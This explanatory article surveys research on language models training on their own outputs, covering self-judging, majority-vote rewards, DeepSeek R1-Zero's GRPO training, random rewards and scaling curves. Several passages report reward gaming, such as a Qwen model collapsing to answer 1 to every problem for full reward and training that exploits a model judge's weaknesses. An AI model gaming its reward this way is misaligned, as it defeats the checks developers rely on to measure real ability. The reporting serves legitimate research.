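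The size of the gain also depends on how scarce real text is. Yang and colleagues compared their method with training a model on the same documents 20 times. Fresh documents would have helped about twice as much as their method did.

Both methods that produced gains were run for only one round, so it is unknown whether a second would add anything. Qwen's gain on GSM8K faded even within that round. To stop training at the peak, a developer would have to keep testing the model on problems with known answers, which is an outside check.

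## Can a model gain by judging its own answers?

Some training loops use human-written problems without an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times and uses its own judgment to select which attempts to learn from. Unlike training on raw samples, this pushes the model toward answers it judges to be better, which is useful only if its judgment is better than chance.

### Votes, grades and confidence

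The simplest signal is a majority vote among the model's final answers. In 2022 Jiaxin Huang and co-authors fine-tuned a language model on worked solutions that agreed with its majority answers, and its reasoning improved. Test-time reinforcement learning, a 2025 method, rewards agreement with the vote and trains on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that using this method with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. Because the model had trained on those questions, this doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

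Voting requires final answers that a program can compare. A model can also grade each attempt, which works for essays and proofs as well as for those answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) made this approach well known.

Training a model on its own confidence, the probability it assigns to its response, requires no grading step. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of fine-tuning, and one round raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% in relative terms on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. The relative gain was 12% on a set of logic questions but under 2% on the school math problems of GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

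### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's judgment is worth before any training takes place. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $\hat u_f(x,y)$ be the model's own grade for that answer. A weight $w$ turns the grade into a decision, for example one for answers to keep and zero for the rest. The kept answers follow the distribution

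$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\; w(\hat u_f(x,y))$$

and the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is average accuracy. If 40% of all answers are right but 55% of the kept ones are, the gap is 15 points.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from several model families. The table gives results for Alibaba's Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

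| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The gap on trivia was close to zero at every model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. Only the largest models could check sudoku solutions well enough to benefit, even though sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. In mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under nearly all judging methods, while most larger models had a modest one. Three ways of asking the 72-billion-weight model to judge its answers gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7.

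The gap in points did not grow steadily with scale, partly because a model that is usually right has few errors left to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also expressed each problem's gap as a share of the model's errors on that problem. With the most suitable grading method, this relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute.

They also let models judge one another. A stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger solver narrowed it because the solver's mistakes were harder to detect. A model that trains on its own judgments is both solver and judge. Even if it becomes a better judge, its remaining errors are likely to be the ones it finds hardest to detect.

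### What can one round gain?

Huang and colleagues write the goal of sharpening, which is to get in one attempt what the model could already find by sampling and judging, as

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\hat\pi(x)$ is the trained model's response and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the original model's score for a response, based on its confidence, a vote or a grade.

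Suppose a model answers 100 problems correctly on 40% of single attempts, and its majority vote is correct on 55 of them. It might be right about 65% of the time on those 55 problems and only 10% of the time on the other 45, where some wrong answer is more common. If training on the majority answers worked perfectly, the model would always give those answers. Its accuracy would rise to 55%, but a second round would gain nothing because a new vote would return the same answers.

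Training is usually less complete. Suppose that each round moves every answer's probability two-thirds of the way towards what the vote recommends.

| | Accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of the vote | Gap | Chance of a right answer in eight attempts at a problem the vote gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0% | 55% | 15.0 | 57% |
| After round 1 | 50.0% | 55% | 5.0 | 24% |
| After round 2 | 53.3% | 55% | 1.7 | 9% |
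| After round 3 | 54.4% | 55% | 0.6 | 3% |

The gains are 10 points, then 3.3, then 1.1. The training also removes correct answers that the vote had rejected, and the last column shows this loss.

Song and colleagues saw both effects when they repeated self-training on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. At first, the two smaller models improved by more than their gap, because training also taught them the answer format the test required.

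All problems share the same weights, so training on one can affect the others, and the 55% is therefore not a strict ceiling. After test-time reinforcement learning, single attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than its majority vote had been before training. Wilson and colleagues explain how this can happen when many of the votes are wrong. Correct votes push the weights partly in a common direction, while wrong votes mostly push in unrelated directions. In a batch of $B$ problems, the common part grows in proportion to $B$ and the unrelated part only in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$. They calculated that in one Qwen model's first training batch, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

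On this account, the effect of wrong verdicts depends on whether the errors resemble one another. If chance reverses each verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one. With 30% of verdicts reversed, the update is 40% as long but points the same way. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share by a rule based on the length of the response, the update no longer pointed in the correct direction. A habit of forgetting to carry the one also produces errors that resemble one another. Even when errors were mostly unrelated, a model trained on true answers ended with a more accurate vote on new problems than one trained on its own verdicts.

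### Fitting a ceiling to the training curve

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the shrinking gap into a pair of equations. They let $U_s$ be the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer, measured as the average of $-\log p$, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answer it selects as best. With $G = U_s - U_v$,

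$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b)$$

Time $t$ counts passes through the training problems. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the speeds at which solving and selecting improve, and $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap drives both. Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, solving catches up with selecting, the gap narrows and progress slows. The solution is

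$$U_s(t) = U_{s,\infty} + A\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

where $A$ is the total improvement still available at the start and $U_{s,\infty}$ is the level at which it stops. A developer could in principle fit this curve to the first few passes and estimate the end point before paying for the rest.

The curve explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten passes with Phi-4-mini, another small Microsoft model. Over the same kind of training, the model's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The close fit is limited support, because many smooth curves that level off would fit ten points well, and fitting a finished run is easier than predicting one. The ceiling is also a level of uncertainty rather than accuracy, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

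Sun and colleagues added solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-V3 to test whether outside help would raise the accuracy ceiling. Accuracy on the MATH training problems rose by a further 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. It made little difference whether the solutions were added early, late or throughout. On GSM8K, where the small models already scored about 88% after self-training, the extra solutions brought no clear benefit.

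### Learning to agree

The fitted curves level off, but longer training can also undo the gain. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward. At each step the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and every answer that matched the majority earned a reward of one. They tested the model on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on.

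At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. Training on MATH or old AIME competition problems brought it to the same peak as training with the true answers. The votes may not explain the whole gain, since random rewards also improved a Qwen mathematics model. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, training with votes reached three-quarters of the final accuracy that true answers gave. This peak came after 400 to 600 steps, and then accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was writing incoherent text and answering 1 to every problem.

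Under a majority-vote reward, a model can earn the highest possible reward by always giving the same answer, even if it is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, this reward drives the probability of the most common answer to one, whether or not it is right. Across many problems, learning to give the same answer to all of them can be easier than learning to solve them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that worked out the right quantity of sugar in a chemistry problem and the right formula for a wheel's speed in a physics problem, but then gave 0 as its final answer to both and received full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that performance fell sharply in three other Qwen models under majority-vote training.

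Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. They could stop training near the peak by testing the model on 1% of DAPO with known answers, although this brings back an outside check. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse over three passes, even when they used the size of the majority to decide which problems were easy. Taking all the votes from the original model, without ever updating them, also stabilized training and gave about the same accuracy as updated votes. This is discouraging for compounding because the improved model's votes were no more useful for training than the original model's.

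### Logic puzzles and a perfect verifier

In the June 2026 study *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google measured how much a model loses by relying on its own judgment. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who lies, so Bob must be a knave and Ann a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

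The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For each training puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. The researchers discarded the rest. They also tried other thresholds. Training then made the good solutions more probable relative to the bad ones. In another version, the model criticized and revised its solutions, and the researchers trained it on pairs of a rejected solution and its accepted revision. For comparison, they also ran the training with a program that had the true solutions in place of the model's judgment.

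| Weights | Before | Self-judged, best threshold | Self-judged with revision | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, and three of its four thresholds made it worse. With revision, the largest model gained 5.3 points, compared with 6.1 under a perfect verifier. Size alone may not explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B, which is larger than the middle Gemma model, rose only from 17.3% to 19.4%, while a perfect verifier raised it to 30.6%.

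Qi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the judging. They gave the models 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. The four-billion-weight model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, which is barely better than chance. After one round of training, it accepted 31 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Its judgment had improved considerably, but the next round still raised its accuracy much less than the first. Over three rounds on the same puzzles, its accuracy went from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%, close to the pattern in the worked example. The last gain is doubtful because three of the four thresholds in round 3 gave scores below the best result of round 2.

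The model could still learn after one self-judged round, since adding a round with the perfect verifier raised its accuracy to 53.2%. The self-judged rounds had mainly sharpened the model, as its chance of solving a puzzle in at least one of 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% at the start to 78.8% after three rounds. Unlike the model in the worked example, it did not lose its rarer solutions.

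The skill carried over to larger puzzles. After three rounds on puzzles with two or three people, accuracy on puzzles with six to eight rose from 10.3% to 19.7%. Using the perfect verifier after the self-judged round brought it to 30.2%.

The researchers also trained the four-billion-weight model on 20,000 examples from a general collection of reasoning problems, many of which no program can check. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems with tables, but did not improve on GSM8K. Its score on the logic puzzles rose by only 2.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's did not rise at all after the same training. Doubling the number of examples slightly lowered some scores.

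### Harder problems in small steps

Small models can keep improving for many more rounds if the problems become harder gradually. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with 14 million weights on two million correctly solved additions of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems with numbers one digit longer, then trained on its answers along with the earlier data. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

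The loop works because a model that has mastered 16-digit addition can usually manage 17 digits. Its answers are then accurate enough for it to master 17 digits by training on them, which prepares it for 18. In this experiment the numbers were written with the last digit first, which makes carrying easier, and the loop needed no filter. With the digits in the usual order, errors in one round caused more errors in the next, and performance collapsed. The wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

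Multiplication required a vote among five separately trained models, rather than among repeated answers from one model. When the models multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit number, they were right 31% of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of them were right 93.3% of the time. With the length filter added, models that started with five-digit numbers could multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. Separate models probably share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model, which would make their votes safer in the way Wilson and colleagues describe. In mazes, a vote among three models worked about as well as a program that checked the paths.

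In copying and addition, the longer a model trained, the further beyond its training lengths it remained accurate, so the researchers could add several lengths per round. This looks more like compounding than anything in the logic-puzzle study. But the researchers used accuracy on problems with known answers to decide how many lengths to add, so the faster schedule depended on an outside check.

Harder problems alone do not explain the difference between the two studies. When Qi and colleagues moved from puzzles with two or three people to puzzles with four or five, their model reached 44.8%, hardly better than when it repeated the easier ones. It had started with 62% accuracy on the easiest puzzles, whereas the addition model had nearly mastered each length before moving on. Addition also uses the same procedure at every length, so a model has only a little more to learn each time. When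 Lee and colleagues removed the intermediate steps from multiplication, the models could not solve even slightly longer problems, so they had no accurate answers to train on. The number of digits also measures difficulty exactly, while most problems in mathematics or language have no comparable measure.

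## How much do models gain when their answers are checked from outside?

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can end up answering 1 to every problem. An answer key or a set of software tests prevents this, because only correct answers earn the reward. Work on such outside checks began with small sets of filtered solutions and led to today's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

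### Filtered self-training

*STaR*, the method that trained GPT-J to add, also worked on questions in ordinary language. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it was shown a few worked examples. Zelikman and colleagues raised this to 68.8% by training it on its own reasoning that had reached the correct answer, and to 72.5% by adding solutions it wrote after seeing the correct answer. Training GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%. GPT-3, about 30 times as large, scored 73.0% after training on answers alone.

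Results were weaker in school mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds. Ten more rounds with hints raised it to only 10.7%. By the time GPT-J's progress levelled off, it had usable solutions to 87% of the CommonsenseQA training questions but only 29% of those in GSM8K.

Bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer also passes a check against an answer key, which is common when there are only five options. Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied solutions to try to solve harder problems, but this made the models worse because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning.

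In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, and the researchers kept up to ten correct ones per problem. The larger model they tested scored 41.0% on new problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. It scored 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions, so repeating the loop helped a little more than sampling more at the start.

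On APPS, a collection of programming exercises, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on new problems, even though its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 programming problems to train on.

They also compared how much the model learned from its own solutions and from human ones, using one of each for the same 5,000 or so mathematics problems. The model learned more from its own. They suggest that its solutions were closer to what it would normally write, which resembles the explanation for Qwen's gains from its own raw text.

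Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models found that the largest model gained little from training on programming data it had generated until Meta ran the code and used the results to find and correct errors, a method called execution feedback.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger experiment. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Each training step went as follows.

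1. The training program picked 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, with its working first and the answer after it.
3. A program checked the solutions. It compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against tests. Solutions also earned a reward for keeping to the required format.
4. The program compared the reward for each solution with the rewards for the other solutions to the same question.
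5. It adjusted the weights to make the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable.

DeepSeek did not use a model as the judge, because it had found that long training tends to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

The comparison in the fourth step produces a number called the advantage. If the solutions to one question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

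$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose there are four solutions and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct one gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training therefore pushes hardest towards a rare success and hardest away from a rare failure. If all four are wrong, no solution stands out and the model learns nothing from the question, as in *STaR*.

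The fifth step changes the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the solution's new probability divided by its old one. Once this ratio passes a limit set by $\varepsilon$, the clip function stops rewarding further movement. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a recent copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

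Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the questions. It took about 101,000 hours of processor time, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. These figures exclude pretraining the base model, which was a far larger job.

### How broad were R1-Zero's gains?

During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model in a single attempt at the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, cutting errors by 74%. A vote among several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's solutions also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens.

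Leaked test problems are unlikely to explain most of this. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, although it acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. More convincingly, R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the base model's training data ended.

The table shows how R1-Zero did elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same base model but had conventional post-training, so the first two columns compare two kinds of post-training and do not show gains over the base model. R1 is the version DeepSeek prepared for general use.

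| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
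| IF-Eval, following instructions about format | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The gains from checking answers clearly extended to science questions that require reasoning, but were close to zero on broad knowledge and software repair. R1-Zero was much worse than V3 at following instructions and handling open-ended requests, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

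DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 with other kinds of training, including training on human-checked examples and the use of a model that scored answers for helpfulness. It used the scoring model for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the scores could keep rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell.

R1-Zero also started from a base model trained partly on the output of other AI systems. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately use synthetic data in pretraining, but the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model was also trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek thinks this training let it produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

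### New ability or greater reliability?

Reinforcement learning may only make a model more likely to produce good solutions that the base model could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some cases. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. This held in mathematics, programming and problems that include images.

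In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

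Accuracy on new problems rose by 15 points in the first 150 steps and by only three in the next 300, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Meanwhile, the model gradually became unable to solve some problems at all.

The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. On AIME 2024, a trained Qwen model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

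Models can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems. The programming results showed the same pattern, and code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which improved far beyond its random starting point. A language model can write vastly more texts than Go has moves, and most texts unlike those it learned in pretraining are nonsense and earn no reward. Training therefore keeps the model close to what it already writes. AlphaGo Zero also used search to find better moves than its network proposed, whereas R1-Zero learned only from its own samples.

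But pass@256 is a very generous definition of existing ability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises that 1% to 90%, pass@256 only rises from 92% to almost 100%, but the model has become useful for the problem.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, with support from theory and experiments, that greater reliability on individual steps can also give a model new abilities. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time.

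*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) disputes the limit more directly, reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning produced strategies the base model could not find even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues trained their models for at most 450 steps and left open whether much longer training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the choice of problems matters too, because a model at first earns no reward on problems that require new kinds of reasoning. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, can prepare the model for them, much as mastering 16-digit addition prepared the small models for 17 digits.

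Earlier results also suggest that training on checked answers doesn't always narrow a model's abilities. PaLM 2 trained with ReST-EM did better than its base model at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tested, although its lead was usually largest with a single attempt.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated. It compares the competing explanations by changing how a base model generates solutions to hard competition problems, and its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". The evidence for greater reliability is strong for short training runs on a fixed set of problems, but weaker for long runs and curricula, where the model can build on skills that the base model did not reliably have.

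### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's score even when the rewards are incorrect. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. For this model and test, only about eight of the 29 points depended on knowing which answers were right.

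A random reward should not move the weights in any particular direction on average, for the same reason that training on all of a model's raw samples does not. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to the clip function. Suppose $\varepsilon$, the relative change in probability at which the clip takes effect, is 0.2, and the model gives some word a probability of 90%. A 20% increase would take this above 100%, so the clip cannot stop an upward push, but it stops a downward push once the probability falls to 72%. Random pushes therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

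One such habit of Qwen's was writing Python code in its reasoning, even though it could not run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of solutions containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% under such rewards. More code was also correlated with higher accuracy on these problems.

A rival explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

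Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and point instead to the strength of the starting model. They also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, whereas in the original experiments Llama and OLMo-2 improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

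*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format. A poor prompt lowers the score before training and makes the later gain look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that a prompt alone can change the outcome of training. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests using random rewards to estimate how much unused ability a model has.

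These findings weaken the evidence for many reported gains on Qwen and MATH-500, but they apply less to R1-Zero. It started from a different model, and memorized answers cannot explain its score on an olympiad held after its training data ended. In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also set $\varepsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual small fraction, which would make the clipping effect small. Some of R1-Zero's gain may still have come from habits that any reward would have strengthened. Measuring how much would require repeating the training with random rewards.

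### How do gains grow with more training?

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) fits a model's success rate $R$ after an amount of training compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 hours of processor time, then with $B = 1$ it scores 45% at that point. The next three doublings of compute raise its score to 50%, 54% and 56.7%.

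The formula separates changes in method that raise the ceiling, $A$, from those that lower $C_{\text{mid}}$ and so get the model to the same ceiling sooner. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the study used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. The study found that a larger model could match one with eight billion weights using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, which suggests that better pretraining makes later training more productive. The study's ScaleRL recipe is therefore a way to predict and improve a training run, and its curves do not imply that all runs share one ceiling.

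Researchers measured these success rates on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. A good fit therefore predicts performance on that kind of problem but gives little evidence of how far the gain will carry over to other kinds.

The ceiling is hard to establish. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both curves explained more than 99% of the variation on average over the range used for fitting. Up to twice that compute, both predicted results reliably for mathematics but less reliably for programming and planning. The plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most research groups can afford, so a short run cannot show whether progress is about to level off.

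Even on the more optimistic curve, gains do not compound, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. AlphaZero-style programs in Hex show the same pattern.

### How large was the step for general capability?

Reasoning models spread quickly after 2024. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that all major general-purpose models were now trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. That year, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say these gains came largely without bigger training runs.

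Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis is the best attempt to measure the effect across many models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. For ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two separate straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

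The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this was because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. R1-Zero's results suggest that this bias matters, because the model had a large advantage in mathematics but almost none on broad knowledge. A twofold to threefold acceleration is therefore a reasonable estimate for checkable tasks, but probably too high for capability as a whole.

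The steeper line also doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated training data. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out long reasoning, and models used more computation on each answer. Better base models and distillation may also have contributed.

The PaLM 2 results show how much extra computation during answering can help without further training. On MATH, the base model scored 44.0% with a vote among 64 answers, higher than the 41.9% the trained model got in a single attempt after three rounds of training. With the same kind of vote, the trained model scored 48.8%, so training on checked answers added 4.8 points over the base model.

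The effects of training and extra computation are harder to separate in reasoning models, because reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to write longer solutions and use the extra length well. Cutting its answers short would remove part of what it learned, and giving the base model more room would not make it check its work. A fairer test would give both models the same total number of tokens and let the base model use them for many short attempts and a vote. Epoch AI's trend lines compare models as their developers released them, so they include the effects of both training and extra computation.

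## Can models invent the problems they train on?

A model that trains on checked answers eventually runs out of problems it can learn from. PaLM 2, for example, seemed to overfit after one round on a small set of programming exercises. Writing more problems by hand is slow, so several research groups have had models write them too.

The loop has two roles: a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts each one several times. One model can play both roles, or two copies can play one each. A verifier grades the attempts, and reinforcement learning uses the grades to train the solver. The proposer's reward usually depends on how often the solver succeeded. Researchers call this asymmetric self-play because the two sides have different jobs, unlike the players in Go.

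### Why middling difficulty?

GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If the attempts are all correct or all wrong, they earn the same reward and the solver learns nothing from the problem.

Problems close to either extreme waste most of the attempts spent on them. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

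$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% when $p$ is 50%, 57% when it is 10% or 90%, and only 8% when it is 1% or 99%.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer the highest reward for problems on which the solver's answers are evenly split. The paper cites a theoretical result that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solver's chance of answering correctly. This quantity is greatest at 50%, but it is only a lower bound, so the solver might still learn more from harder problems.

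Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, set the reward to $1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, and to zero if $s$ is 0 or 1. This seems to favour nearly impossible problems. But with only a few attempts, a nearly impossible problem usually looks completely impossible and earns nothing. With eight attempts the expected reward is

$$1 - p - (1-p)^8$$

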